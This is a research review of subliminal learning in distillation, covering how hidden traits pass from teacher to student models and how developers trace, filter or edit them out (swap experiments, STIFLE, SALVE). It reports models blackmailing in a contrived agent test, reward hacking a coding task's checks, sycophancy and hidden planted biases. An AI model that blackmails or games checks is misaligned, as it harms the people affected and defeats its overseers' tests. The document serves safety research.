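The markers can't be essential in every model. Preferences still passed from teacher to student in the Pythia and OLMo base models, where the training and test prompts were plain sentences with no fixed name or marker in common.

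The best temperature for the teacher to write its numbers at depends on the animal. A preference for cats transferred best when the teacher always wrote its most likely token, and a preference for eagles when it chose more randomly. The researchers hypothesize that a confident teacher's trait shows in its first choice, while a less certain teacher's trait shows in how often it picks each alternative. Lowering the temperature therefore doesn't reliably remove a trait.

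### Possible reasons for the conflicting results

The difference between chat and base models does not explain the optimizer results. SGD worked in Pythia, a base model, and in several chat models, but it failed in the chat models that Blank and colleagues tested. The difference could still matter for transfer between model families. The systematic evidence that preferences transfer between families through numbers comes from small base models. Tests in chat models have mostly failed, although Tang and colleagues note that Schrodi and colleagues saw a few modest successes.

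How the teacher got its trait matters more. In Morgulis and Hewitt's study, steered teachers passed on preferences under full fine-tuning, and Blank and colleagues saw a weaker version of this effect when they steered their own teachers. Fine-tuned teachers can pass on a trait less strongly than prompted ones. Students of a Qwen teacher fine-tuned to love cats named cats in 19.2 percent of answers after nine passes over the data, compared with 67.7 percent after two passes for students of a prompted teacher. Prompted teachers can also pass on traits under full fine-tuning, as Feng's did.

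Both patterns fit the simpler explanation that a student needs a strong enough total signal, which can come from a stronger teacher, more varied data or better-tuned training. This probably explains the conflicting results on Llama 3.1. Hadley and Gultepe used 30,000 examples and searched for good settings, and their students almost always named the teacher's animal. Nief and colleagues used 10,000 examples, varied mainly the rank, and saw almost no effect. But signal strength doesn't explain why SGD worked and AdamW failed when Pythia students trained on the same 10,000 lists with full fine-tuning.

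Measuring a trait by sampled answers could hide small effects. During one of Feng's full fine-tuning runs, the probability of "cat" rose steadily for a thousand steps while the model's sampled answers almost never mentioned cats. The sampling software discards unlikely tokens, so the word could not appear until its probability was high enough. Reading the probability directly would have revealed the trait much earlier.

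Scoring a single word can also miss gains in related traits, which Zhao and Zhong found in students that shared the teacher's base model. But the choice of measure can't explain every failure to find transfer. Tang and colleagues measured exact probabilities and still found none with AdamW and full fine-tuning.

These points make the conflict between findings on different base models look smaller. Blank and colleagues tested ten combinations of models and animals, each with one training recipe. In the pretraining study, only about one run in six succeeded when the models differed in size or architecture. If each of the ten tests had that chance of success, all ten would fail about 16 percent of the time. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and standards of success. Still, the early failures are good evidence against a large effect but only weak evidence against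 a small one.

The pretraining study is also evidence against the strictest forms of two explanations: Blank and colleagues' steering vectors and Hadley and Gultepe's accidental connections. Both can explain why transfer is much weaker between different models, but neither predicts that any transfer would remain. Perhaps similar training leads different models to form some of the same connections.

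Nobody has explained why Blank and colleagues couldn't reproduce Nief and colleagues' success with SGD, or why higher ranks need more data in one case but work better in another. It is also unclear whether large chat models from different families would pass preferences to one another through numbers if researchers tried as many training settings as the pretraining study did. A negative result from such a search would be much more informative than the existing ones.

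### Evidence for each choice

| Choice | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher with a different base model, using its text | Blank and colleagues saw no clear transfer between families or sizes. Tang and colleagues found weak transfer across every difference they tested. | Strong that it reduces subliminal learning. Weak that it prevents it. It does not stop a student from imitating visible traits. |
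| Teacher with a different base model, using its probabilities | Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs, partly through the trait's own words. | Moderate that it gives little protection. The tests covered small models and simple preferences. |
| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | Nief and colleagues and Blank and colleagues saw no transfer from prompted teachers. Feng found it with up to a million examples, and Morgulis and Hewitt with steered teachers. | Strong that it blocks weak signals in small datasets. Moderate that it fails with more data or a stronger teacher. |
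| LoRA rank | Nief and colleagues found a best rank for each animal. Feng found transfer at every rank after tuning the learning rate and adding data. | Strong that no rank is safe in general. Weak on how rank affects other traits. |
| SGD instead of Adam | It failed for Blank and colleagues but worked for three other groups after tuning. | Moderate that it is not a safeguard. The conflict remains unexplained. |
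| Prompt format | Nief and colleagues found that a preference could nearly vanish under a different system prompt. Base models passed preferences without a shared prompt. | Strong that evaluators should test with the training prompt as well as others. Weak that changing the prompt removes a trait. |

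## Tracing an inherited trait to its source and removing it

No choice of teacher or training setting reliably blocks a trait, so developers may have to remove one that a student model has already picked up. In several experiments from 2026, keeping the training prompts but having another model answer a few hundred of them removed most of the trait, whereas deleting the examples that showed the trait and training again had little effect.

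### Swapping Gemini's answers

In June 2026, Josh Engels and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tried to trace three traits that Gemini 3 Flash shows after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Google DeepMind had already found that pretraining and SFT together account for most of Gemini's safety behavior. The first trait is negative emotion under repeated criticism, and the second is date confusion, where the model doubts that the year is 2026. The third is blackmail in a contrived test, where an AI agent reading a company's email learns of an executive's affair and can use it as leverage. A grader model scored the responses in all three tests.

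The researchers compared Gemini's SFT pipeline with Olmo 3's. The pipelines differ in base model, prompts and answers, and Olmo shows none of the three traits after SFT. Putting parts of Olmo's pipeline into Gemini's can therefore reveal which part a trait depends on.

They took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data and trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash separately on four sets of answers to them. One set was Olmo's original data. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Z.AI's GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the other three. The base model and prompts were the same each time, so any difference between the students had to come from the answers or from chance.

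Date confusion and blackmail persisted when the student trained on answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when it trained on Olmo's data. Students generally scored higher when their teachers did. But students doubted the date less often than their teachers and blackmailed more often, so a developer can't predict a student's rate from its teacher's rate alone.

The blackmail result also depends partly on a model's ability to identify an opportunity for blackmail. Olmo almost never identified one in its reasoning. The Gemini student trained on Olmo's data did so slightly less often than the other students, which may explain a little of its low score. But it was also the least likely to go through with blackmail after identifying an opportunity.

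Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the researchers replaced Gemini's prompts with Olmo's, and after that it made little difference which model wrote the answers. The source could be Gemini's prompts themselves, or frustrated answers that Gemini's teacher gives only to those prompts. Pretraining also seems to contribute, because Olmo's base model showed significantly less negative emotion than Gemini's after training on the same data.

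### Why swapping reveals more than deleting

Deleting a group of examples tests whether the student needs that group to learn the trait. If several groups can each teach it, deleting any one changes nothing, and a developer might wrongly conclude that the group has no influence. Deleting most of the data would avoid this problem, but the student might then overfit to the few examples left. A swap keeps every prompt and replaces only answers, so researchers can change from a few dozen answers to all 10,000. Swapping also affects the student more strongly than deleting, because the student learns a different way to answer those prompts instead of getting no training on them.

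Google DeepMind first mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers at random. Date confusion rose roughly in proportion to Gemini's share of the answers. Blackmail seemed to emerge with fewer of Gemini's answers, although those results were noisier.

The researchers then chose prompts by content. For date confusion, they picked the 734 prompts for which either model's answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, they picked the 540 for which either answer involved roleplay. These groups make up 7.3 and 5.4 percent of the data. The table shows what happened to the related trait when they swapped or deleted each group, next to the predictions of a simple model with invented numbers:

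| Answers to the chosen prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Observed result | Strength of the trait in the simple model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Trait appears | 0.72 |
| Deleted | Olmo's | Almost no change from all-Olmo data | 0 |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Trait disappears | 0.28 |
| Deleted | Gemini's | Almost no change from all-Gemini data | 1 |

The simple model treats the student's behavior in the blackmail test as a weighted average over its training examples. Gemini's answers count as 1 and Olmo's as 0. Suppose 500 roleplay examples each have a weight of 50, because they resemble the test, and the other 9,500 each have a weight of 1. If Olmo answers the roleplay prompts and Gemini answers the rest, the average is

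9,500 / (500 × 50 + 9,500) = 0.28

If the developer deletes the roleplay prompts instead, every remaining example counts as 1, so the average is still 1. The weak influence of the other answers now determines the behavior because no more relevant examples remain. Google DeepMind describes this as adjacent behavior that "leaks in" to fill the gap.

In this model, the swap works even though all of Gemini's answers carry the trait equally. A successful swap therefore identifies prompts whose answers strongly influence the trait, but it doesn't show that those answers are the only source. In the deletion runs, Gemini's other answers were enough to teach the trait, so it had other sources too.

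The team also tried three other groups: 210 prompts that either model refused, 89 refused prompts from the safety dataset WildGuardMix, and 2,327 prompts for which an answer mentioned a possible simulation. None of these groups affected date confusion more than expected for its size. Almost every intervention changed the blackmail rate. Adding Gemini's answers to only the 89 WildGuardMix prompts, less than 1 percent of the data, raised it.

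Engels and Nanda think that Gemini blackmails because it readily plays roles, and that a student that inherits this readiness also blackmails. This explanation is plausible for such a contrived test, but it doesn't easily explain why Gemini's answers to refused prompts have a similar effect.

### A replication with open models

Few people outside Google can train a Gemini base model. Arthur Conmy, working independently in 2026, repeated much of the study with open models. For each trait, Conmy had a teacher model answer 20,000 prompts sampled from Olmo 3's SFT data, then used LoRA to train a student model from another family on the answers. In the negative-emotion experiment, generating the answers cost about $3 and a training run cost about $30.

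The teacher for negative emotion was Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B, and the student was Qwen3.5-9B-Base. A grader scored each reply from 0 to 10 by its most negative passage. Before training, Conmy used a grader to delete every example that scored 1 or more, which removed 1,011 of the 20,000. The student still averaged 0.68 on the test. Conmy then ran the grader three times and deleted every example that any run flagged. This removed 1,988 examples, but the student's average only fell to 0.63, and the ranges across training runs overlapped. Both averages were higher than a control student's, which was taught by Llama 3.1 70B.

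The stricter filter flagged little more of importance, since 93 percent of the additional examples never scored above 2. The inherited trait was also mild. Much of the student's average came from replies scored 1 or 2, and its worst replies were less intense than Gemma's, although one contained the sentence "My mind is going around the drain". Longer replies give a model more chances to write something negative, but the difference from the control remained after Conmy adjusted for length.

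For the other two traits, Conmy also tried adding or substituting another model's answers:

| Measure | Blackmail | Denial of documented facts about China |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Gemma 4 31B, about 100% | Qwen3.5-9B, about 44% |
| Student before training | Nemotron 3 Super, 4.7% | Llama 3.2 3B base model, about 1% |
| Student after training | 25.8% | More than 30% |
| After deleting related examples | 26.2% | About 35% |
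| After using another model's answers | 8.7% | About 5% |

In the blackmail experiment, the related examples were 844 roleplay prompts, about 4 percent of the data. Deleting them had no meaningful effect, but having Qwen3.5-9B answer them instead undid about four-fifths of the increase in blackmail. Qwen blackmailed in only 2 percent of trials, so Gemma's remaining 19,000 or so answers probably still had some influence. The 25.8 percent figure combines 450 trials from three training runs, which ranged from 21 to 31 percent. The result with Qwen's answers is well outside that range, while the rise after deletion is far too small to distinguish from the variation between runs.

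The China experiment used questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as Tiananmen. A filter for sensitive content could do little, because it found only 4 sensitive answers among the 20,000. So Conmy wrote 660 new prompts about China and added them to the data. The student denied 48 percent of the facts when Qwen had answered these prompts, but only about 5 percent when Gemma 3 27B had answered them honestly.

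These two students differed in only about 3 percent of their training data, so the comparison is strong evidence that the added answers mattered. The rise from 1 percent is less certain, because a base model that hasn't learned to answer questions may deny few facts only because it fails to give clear answers. The test questions were new but covered the same general subject as the 660 prompts, so the result doesn't show whether honest answers about China would make the student more honest about anything else.

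Some students inherited little or no blackmail behavior. Qwen3.5-9B-Base, for example, blackmailed in 0 to 1 percent of trials after training on Gemma 4's answers. In one case it labeled the emails about the affair as personal and ignored them. Conmy considered whether Qwen couldn't use the email tool. But Qwen and Nemotron both used tools inconsistently and still engaged with the scenario, so the difference between them remains unexplained.

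Llama 3.2 3B blackmailed in at most 1 of 30 trials, but it could hardly perform the task, so its low score is little evidence of whether it inherited the trait. In one version of the task, it wrote as many as 80 emails while impersonating every character. In a stricter version, nearly half of its outputs broke down into gibberish or stray formatting.

The grader also made mistakes. It flagged one Llama output as blackmail by the AI agent when the model was playing the executive and threatening his mistress. Conmy caught this by reading the output, but nobody can read every response in a large study.

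Conmy set date confusion aside because none of the tested models, including Gemini 3 Flash, doubted the date. With only 64 responses from each model, a model that doubted the date almost 5 percent of the time could still show no cases, so the test might have missed a rare trait. The test also differed from the original, which used more documents and an SFT-only version of Gemini.

### When deleting examples is enough

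Deletion can work when the source of a trait is concentrated and the filter finds nearly all of it. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, built such a case with Engels and Nanda as supervisors. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. They then used several methods to rank the examples by their likely influence, deleted the top half and retrained:

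| How the researchers chose what to delete | Share of risky advice deleted, % | Misaligned answers after retraining, % |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0 | 18.7 |
| At random | 50 | 13.9 |
| Influence estimated from gradients | 71 | 12.2 |
| Similarity of changes in activations | 68 | 6.1 |
| A simple classifier on activations | 76 | 2.7 |
| A grader model reading each example | 97 | 0.0 |

The classifier removed most of the misalignment even though it missed almost a quarter of the risky advice, so a filter needn't be perfect. But half of the training data here had nothing to do with the trait, and the harmful half was easy to recognize.

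The same methods did poorly on ordinary Olmo data. Rosser and Lee used LoRA to train a late pretraining version of Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 of its SFT examples. They studied seven habits, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal and telling users that their feelings are valid. For nearly all seven, deleting the top-ranked 10 percent of examples worked no better than deleting 10 percent at random. Only about 0.2 percent of the examples contained wording similar to "your feelings are valid", yet the student used such wording as often as before.

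When Rosser and Lee trained the model on coding problems alone, most of the habits still appeared, though bold text and validation of feelings were less prominent. They think the model had already learned many of these habits as part of how an assistant behaves, because Olmo's late pretraining includes assistant-style text, and that SFT on almost any subject then brings them out. Deletion worked somewhat better when they started from an earlier version of Olmo, which supports this explanation.

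Refusal was the exception. Deleting examples reduced it, and training on code alone didn't raise it, but adding the top-ranked refusal examples to the coding data did. SFT therefore seems to have taught refusal through a fairly specific group of examples.

Changing the answers doesn't always help either. Rosser and Lee removed the bold markers from their training data, but the student model still used bold just as often. One reader who tried to repeat this reported a different starting rate of bold text and found that removing bold from other parts of the data did help, so the result needs a proper replication.

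A filter can also fail by leaving obvious examples behind. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports tests on a 32-billion-parameter coding agent whose training data included reward hacking, or gaming a task's checks instead of solving the task. Deleting every example with a hack kept hacking below roughly 5 percent of tasks, but deleting only the flagged examples, 10 percent of the data, did not. In practice, developers rarely have the perfect labels needed to delete every hack.

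### Seven explanations for why filters fail

Engels and Nanda list seven possible reasons why a trait might survive filtering. Their swaps weaken several of them for date confusion and blackmail:

| Possible explanation | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|
| The student generalizes from mild examples that the filter misses | Plausible |
| Subliminal learning carries the trait through unrelated answers | Weakened as the main cause, but still possible |
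| The student learns that it is Gemini and adopts traits it associated with Gemini during pretraining | Weakened in its simple form |
| The student learns a general character from the answers, and that character includes the trait | Plausible |
| The prompts don't cover the test situation, so the student falls back on pretraining | Doesn't explain the effect of changing teachers |
| The choice of prompts causes the trait, whoever answers them | Doesn't explain the effect of changing teachers |
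| Pretraining fixes the trait, and no SFT data can remove it | Contradicted, because other teachers' answers removed it |

Both explanations about prompts remain possible for negative emotion, which fell when the researchers changed the prompts. They can also matter when a filter removes prompts unevenly. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a filter left only 22 of 60 prompts in the worst case, but all 60 for the control teachers. In 8 of 10 conditions, students tended to show more of the trait when fewer examples had survived the filter. The pattern was not statistically significant, and teachers with stronger traits may both lose more examples and pass on more of the trait. Still, it is a reason to check which prompts remain, as well as whether each remaining answer looks clean.

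Conmy tested whether the Qwen student inherited Gemma's negative emotion because it had learned to call itself Gemma. Conmy deleted every answer that mentioned Gemma, Google or a related name, then retrained the student. It no longer identified itself as Gemma, but it showed just as much negative emotion. The student therefore didn't need the name to inherit the trait, though it could still have linked Gemma's style with negative emotion. In the Gemini study, the three traits also responded differently to the same swaps, which would be surprising if a single Gemini identity controlled all of them.

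The evidence against subliminal learning is weaker than it seemed in June. Google DeepMind argued that subliminal learning should not work between Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro because they started from different initial weights. But Tang and colleagues have since found that some transfer occurs without shared initial weights, though it is usually much weaker, so a small subliminal effect remains possible.

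Better evidence is that some subjects mattered more than others. Gemini's answers to prompts involving dates were enough to produce date confusion, while other groups of answers had no more effect than their size would suggest. Subliminal learning alone doesn't obviously explain this difference. But some of the date answers may have openly doubted the date, and a student model could have simply imitated them. It is harder to explain why the trait survives when those answers are removed, and subliminal learning could still be part of the reason.

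Engels and Nanda could not decide which of the two remaining explanations was right, mild examples or a general character. Conmy's negative-emotion data fits the first, since faint signs of frustration are easy to miss and their effect on a student could add up over thousands of answers. In the China experiment, almost no answers dealt with the censored subjects, so mild examples would have to come from more distant topics, perhaps politics in general. The habits that appeared after Rosser and Lee trained on code alone fit the general-character explanation better.

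Training students on narrower and narrower parts of a teacher's data would be a useful test. If the trait disappears once general political answers are removed, mild examples are the likely cause. If it also passes through the teacher's code, a general character or subliminal learning becomes more likely. Comparing students from different model families could help distinguish between those two.

### From measurement to retesting

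A developer can turn these experiments into five steps: measure, swap, locate, rewrite and retest. The developer should measure the teacher, the student, a control and a model known to show the trait. Without that last model, a score of zero may only mean that the test is insensitive. Someone should read a sample of the responses that the grader flagged and a sample of those it didn't. At least three training runs per condition are advisable, because the blackmail rates in Conmy's experiments varied so much between runs on identical data.

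To swap teachers, the developer trains the same base model on the same few thousand prompts, with answers from the original teacher in one run and from models without the trait in others. Using two or more replacement teachers helps rule out a quirk of any one of them. If the trait changes with the teacher, the developer next looks for the prompts that contribute most to it. If it doesn't, as with Gemini's negative emotion, the developer should compare different sets of prompts or different base models before rewriting answers.

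Finding the important prompts can take some guesswork, because they may have no obvious connection to the trait. Engels noticed that roleplay mattered after testing different parts of the Olmo data and finding that one part with a lot of roleplay had a large effect on blackmail. Reading the data is often not enough. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) asked machine learning researchers to predict the side effects of 64 datasets. The researchers were right in 63 percent of trials, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

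Usage data can narrow the search for a trait's source. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. A "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning and found that the reward for this personality favored answers with such creatures in 76.2 percent of the datasets it checked. Some of the resulting text had probably entered later supervised fine-tuning data, where the company found many mentions of the creatures.

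That source lay one stage before SFT, so if OpenAI had cleaned only the SFT data, the reward would still have encouraged more mentions of goblins. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then and still overused the words, so the company added an instruction against them in its coding agent. The account is therefore clearer about how OpenAI found the source than about how well the repair worked.

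Once the developer has found which prompts matter by swapping one group at a time, they can keep those prompts and have a model without the trait answer them. If the data contains too few relevant prompts, as in the China experiment, the developer can write new ones. The replacement model also needs a full check, because it is a teacher too and could pass on other traits. For example, Gemma 3 27B supplied the honest answers about China, but it also passed on negative emotion in Conmy's first experiment.

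Which model rewrites the training answers can also affect how much ability the student keeps. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that training lowered the student's score on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, by less when the student rewrote the teacher's answers in its own words. When the teacher did the rewriting, the target traits became stronger. A developer replacing unwanted behavior may therefore have to accept some loss of ability to get a stronger correction, although these experiments covered only two artificial traits.

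Rewriting can also save training data that would otherwise be deleted. In *AgenticRoboRL* (2026), some of a teacher's answers relied on memory that the student didn't have. Excluding them raised a robot planner's success rate from 18.1 to 55.2 percent, while rewriting them and keeping the ones a grader approved raised it to 64.6 percent. The rewritten dataset was about 50 percent larger, so the gain may come from more data as well as better answers.

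Even a well-chosen correction may only partly work. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), researchers searched for prompts whose answers would teach specific bad habits, such as flattering replies to physics questions. Their corrections for four habits reduced them on average, but only the drop in invented links to sensitive resources was statistically significant.

Retesting should therefore repeat the original measurements on new prompts and check related behaviors, such as other forms of dishonesty after dishonesty about China has been corrected. It should also continue through later training, which can bring a suppressed behavior back. A suitable test, from *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026), is to fine-tune the model further on 6,000 reasoning examples that don't target the old behavior and measure that behavior at several points along the way.

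The developer also has to check whether the correction removed useful abilities. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's discovery that business-skills data used to train Claude Opus 4.7 had made the model more dishonest. Anthropic left that part of the training out of Opus 4.8. The blogger Zvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that honesty improved considerably, but that the model became somewhat worse at handling adversarial situations and prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in text the model reads. This is probably because the omitted training had also taught the model to handle both.

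## Screening data and students for traits nobody has named

The methods in the previous section start by measuring a trait, so they can't help with one that nobody has thought to measure. Researchers have proposed several ways to search for unknown traits, either in the data before training or in the student afterwards. They have tested these mostly on artificial cases where they already knew the trait, such as a teacher instructed to love an animal.

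### Why filters and graders miss traits

In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) tested filters in a favourable case, where they already knew which animal each teacher preferred. They deleted answers that named the animal, then had GPT-4.1 look for subtler references. They kept an answer only if GPT-4.1 gave a probability of less than one in 100 million to any verdict other than "no reference". For lists of human names from a teacher that preferred lions, GPT-4.1 rejected more than three-quarters of the lists that had passed the first check, often because of names like Leo and Lionel. For news summaries from a teacher that preferred whales, the filters rejected only 285 of 15,000. In both cases, students trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference.

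A developer who doesn't know the trait can't write such a filter. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried a keyword search and a GPT-4o grader on four datasets written to carry a hidden bias. Neither predicted any bias. After training on one of the datasets, Qwen3-14B named Ronald Reagan as its favorite leader 98.4 percent of the time, up from 9.4 percent.

Removing the word that reveals a trait from the training signal can also fail to block the trait. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) distilled language models from teachers that favored a company, but masked the company's name so that the students never trained on it directly. The students' probability for the name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its starting value, because the preference passed through tokens entangled with the name. Editing the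 output layer to separate the name from those tokens nearly eliminated the effect, while random edits of the same size left it intact.

### Comparing several datasets from one teacher

In October 2026, Egan and colleagues introduced STIFLE (Shared Trait Identification From Learned Ensembles). It relies on the idea that a teacher's hidden trait affects everything it generates in much the same way, while the skills in its data vary from task to task.

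The method starts with several datasets that one teacher wrote for different tasks. The developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the same base model on each dataset and records the change in its weights:

Δ_j = θ_j − θ_base

The average of these changes, Δ̄, contains the trait but usually points mostly toward shared skills. STIFLE therefore also computes S, a matrix that describes how the changes vary around their average, and estimates the trait's direction as

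û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / |S⁻¹Δ̄|

When the trait and the skills vary independently, applying S⁻¹ divides the average change in each direction by its variance. An example with invented numbers shows the effect:

| Dataset | Change along the trait | Change along a skill |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.9 | 2 |
| Minerals | 1.1 | 2 |
| Mathematics | 0.9 | 6 |
| Summaries | 1.1 | 6 |
| Average | 1 | 4 |
| Variance | 0.01 | 4 |
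| Average divided by variance | 100 | 1 |

The skill is four times as large as the trait in the average change, but the division makes the trait a hundred times as large as the skill. Egan and colleagues prove that the squared share of û pointing away from the trait is at most about (ρ_trait/ρ_skill)², where ρ is the variance divided by the square of the average. That bound is (0.01/0.25)², or 0.0016, in this example. Each change in their experiments had about 20 million numbers, but there were only nine changes, so the calculation reduces to solving a nine-by-nine system.

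So far the developer has a direction in the weights but no description of it. To find out what it does, they edit a student's own change, Δ, by an adjustable amount α:

θ(α) = θ_base + Δ − α⟨Δ, û⟩û

At α = 1, the edit removes everything the student learned along û. Larger values push the student in the opposite direction. With α between about 5 and 8, students mentioned the hidden animal even when answering questions like "What is the capital of France?", which would tell a developer what to test for. They also mentioned it when asked for a least favorite. The direction seems to represent the animal as a topic as well as a liking for it. Above about 8, the students' output became incoherent.

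Once the trait has a name, the developer writes a test for it and chooses the smallest α at which the test no longer detects the trait. The edit can therefore remove the trait before release, but it doesn't stop a student from learning it.

### Results on eight tasks

Because STIFLE needs varied data, Egan and colleagues built seven new tasks and added the mathematics reasoning that Cloud and colleagues had used to pass on misalignment. They prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love one of nine animals and trained copies of it with LoRA at rank 8. All eight tasks passed on at least some of the preferences, but unevenly:

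| What the teacher wrote | How well the preferences passed |
|---|---|
| Human names | Strongly for all nine animals |
| Minerals and chemical elements | Next most strongly among the word lists, varying by animal |
| Colors and musical instruments | Less consistently |
| Reasoning on common-sense questions | Weakly, until the test questions also asked for reasoning |
| Reasoning on mathematics problems | The same pattern, but weaker on average |
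| News summaries | Almost 100 percent for whales, none for giraffes |

The researchers don't explain why summaries carried a love of whales but not of giraffes. The strong result for names may be partly ordinary imitation, since the teacher clearly chose names that resemble its animal and GPT-4.1 may have missed some of them. For the reasoning tasks, a tester who used only the standard animal questions could have concluded that almost nothing had passed to the student.

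Adding number lists and code gave ten students per animal. To test STIFLE on one task, the researchers estimated û from the other nine students and then edited the tenth. They report that for every task, some α up to 1 removed the preference without harming task performance. When α was between 1 and 5, the preference returned and performance fell sharply, so a developer has little room to set α too high.

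A more capable student could lose more performance. For six of the ten tasks, performance meant continuing a list with valid items in the right format, which is easy to preserve. Mathematics, common-sense questions and summaries are better tests, and the researchers had no suitable measure for code.

The experiments were also an unusually simple test of STIFLE. Each teacher was the students' own starting model with one added instruction, so love of an animal was almost the only consistent difference between teacher and student. A real teacher also has a consistent tone, layout and level of caution. STIFLE always returns some direction, so with a real teacher it might return one of these instead of a rarer and more harmful trait. Egan and colleagues acknowledge that the result needs interpretation, but they report no false-positive rate for teachers without a trait. They also haven't tested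 traits that appear only under certain conditions and so could violate the assumption of consistency.

### Searching for a prompt that explains the data

A developer with only one dataset can use SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization), which three Stanford researchers introduced in September 2026 in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. SALVE looks for a system prompt that makes the model likely to write the same data, without training the model's weights on it.

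The reasoning is simplest when a prompted teacher shares the student's weights. Let s* be the teacher's hidden prompt and s any other prompt. The expected loss of the unchanged model on the teacher's answers, when it receives s, is

L(s) = H(p(y | x, s*)) + KL(p(y | x, s*) ‖ p(y | x, s))

averaged over the requests x. The first term, the teacher's entropy, doesn't depend on s. The KL divergence is zero when s equals s*, so with enough unfiltered data no prompt fits better than the teacher's own.

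Searching every possible text is impossible, so SALVE takes a shortcut:

1. It puts 128 adjustable vectors where the system prompt would go and trains them on the data, leaving the model frozen. These vectors work like a prompt but don't correspond to readable words.
2. It asks the model to repeat its system prompt. The model then often describes in words what the vectors make it do.
3. It builds the description one sentence at a time. In each of 12 rounds, it samples 16 possible next sentences for each of the four best drafts, measures how well each result predicts 256 training examples, and keeps the best four.

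The researchers ran SALVE 20 times on number lists from Qwen teachers prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. It identified the right animal in 18 runs. On average, its prompts closed about three-quarters of the gap in loss between Qwen's default prompt and the teacher's real one. An earlier method that also has the model describe trained vectors identified the animal in 17 runs. Seven methods that search directly over text never identified it. One of them, which had GPT-5.4-mini read examples and propose prompts, produced descriptions like "You are a strict numeric puzzle solver."

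SALVE also recovered the animal from data that barely changed the preferences of Llama 3 students under ordinary LoRA training. The preference appeared when the researchers either added 16 random tokens to the system prompt in both training and testing or trained only the model's input embeddings. A trial student that shows no trait under one training method is therefore weak evidence that the data carries none.

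### What SALVE found in preference data

The researchers next used 740,000 pairs of answers from Tulu 2.5, a public collection. Using Aden-Ali and colleagues' method, they selected 25,000 pairs that would make a student sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear) and another 25,000 that would make it misaligned. They ran SALVE three times on each set with each of five models, four of them unrelated to the model used to select the pairs.

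To score the results, Claude Sonnet 5 read each recovered prompt and predicted five ways training might change the model. A separate judge, also Claude Sonnet 5, checked whether any of the five matched the real trait. The success rate, averaged over repeated attempts, was 0.62 for sycophancy and 0.74 for misalignment.

Individual runs were much less reliable than these averages suggest. Five of the 15 sycophancy runs scored 0.1 or less, and one produced a prompt for unkind answers, nearly the opposite of the trait. Another produced a prompt that included a promise to give only compliments and a warning about being "very judgmental about carbs", a detail the model had apparently made up. A developer should run the search several times and look for what the prompts have in common.

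As a control, the researchers ran SALVE on pairs chosen at random. All 15 prompts scored zero for misalignment and 13 scored zero for sycophancy. One of the other two was an empty prompt that scored 0.4, presumably because sycophancy is a natural guess when there is nothing to read. The control shows that SALVE rarely points to these two traits without cause, but it doesn't give an overall false-positive rate. Claude had to make five predictions every time, and the researchers didn't count how many of them pointed to other traits that weren't there.

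In the control, two of OLMo 3's three prompts began "You are DeepSeek R1". The name can't have come from the preference data, because Tulu 2.5 dates from 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. It probably came from OLMo's own training, which included answers written by R1. A recovered prompt can therefore reflect the model describing the data instead of the data itself.

SALVE did much worse when a steering vector, not a prompt, gave the teacher its preference, naming the animal in only 22 of 108 runs. In another 36, its candidates included a prompt that named the animal, but it selected one that fit the data better. A single prompt may also capture only a dataset's most obvious effect, which for ordinary training data could be the task itself. When the researchers mixed the animal data with neutral numbers, SALVE kept naming the animal at roughly the mixing levels where students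 still acquired the preference. They didn't test whether SALVE can also name a trait that comes from a small part of a varied collection.

### Predicting a shift from activations

Wang and colleagues use a simpler calculation. They run the dataset through the untrained model and average its activations at the last token of each example, which gives one vector, h, per layer. They then ask the model test questions while adding that vector to its activations:

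ã = a + αh

If the model names Reagan more often with the vector added, the method predicts that training on the data will have the same effect. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, as percentages of answers that named the target:

| Target of the hidden bias | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
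| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The panda and United Kingdom predictions are close. The Reagan prediction is in the right direction but too small, since it implied a moderate change and the actual change was nearly total. The New York prediction is wrong, because training almost eliminated that answer. The researchers also reported the best result over a range of α values, and a developer who hasn't yet trained the student may not know which value is best.

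On ordinary data, the method predicted no change for any of the four targets, but the researchers counted any change below a chosen threshold as zero. This result does not measure the method's false-positive rate. The calculation took roughly a fifth of the computing time of a LoRA run on Qwen, and less on Gemma.

The developer still has to supply the questions, but trying hundreds of them is practical because each takes few resources. Counting every answer, rather than only one target answer, would also help, because Zhao and Zhong found that training often strengthens both the teacher's traits and related ones.

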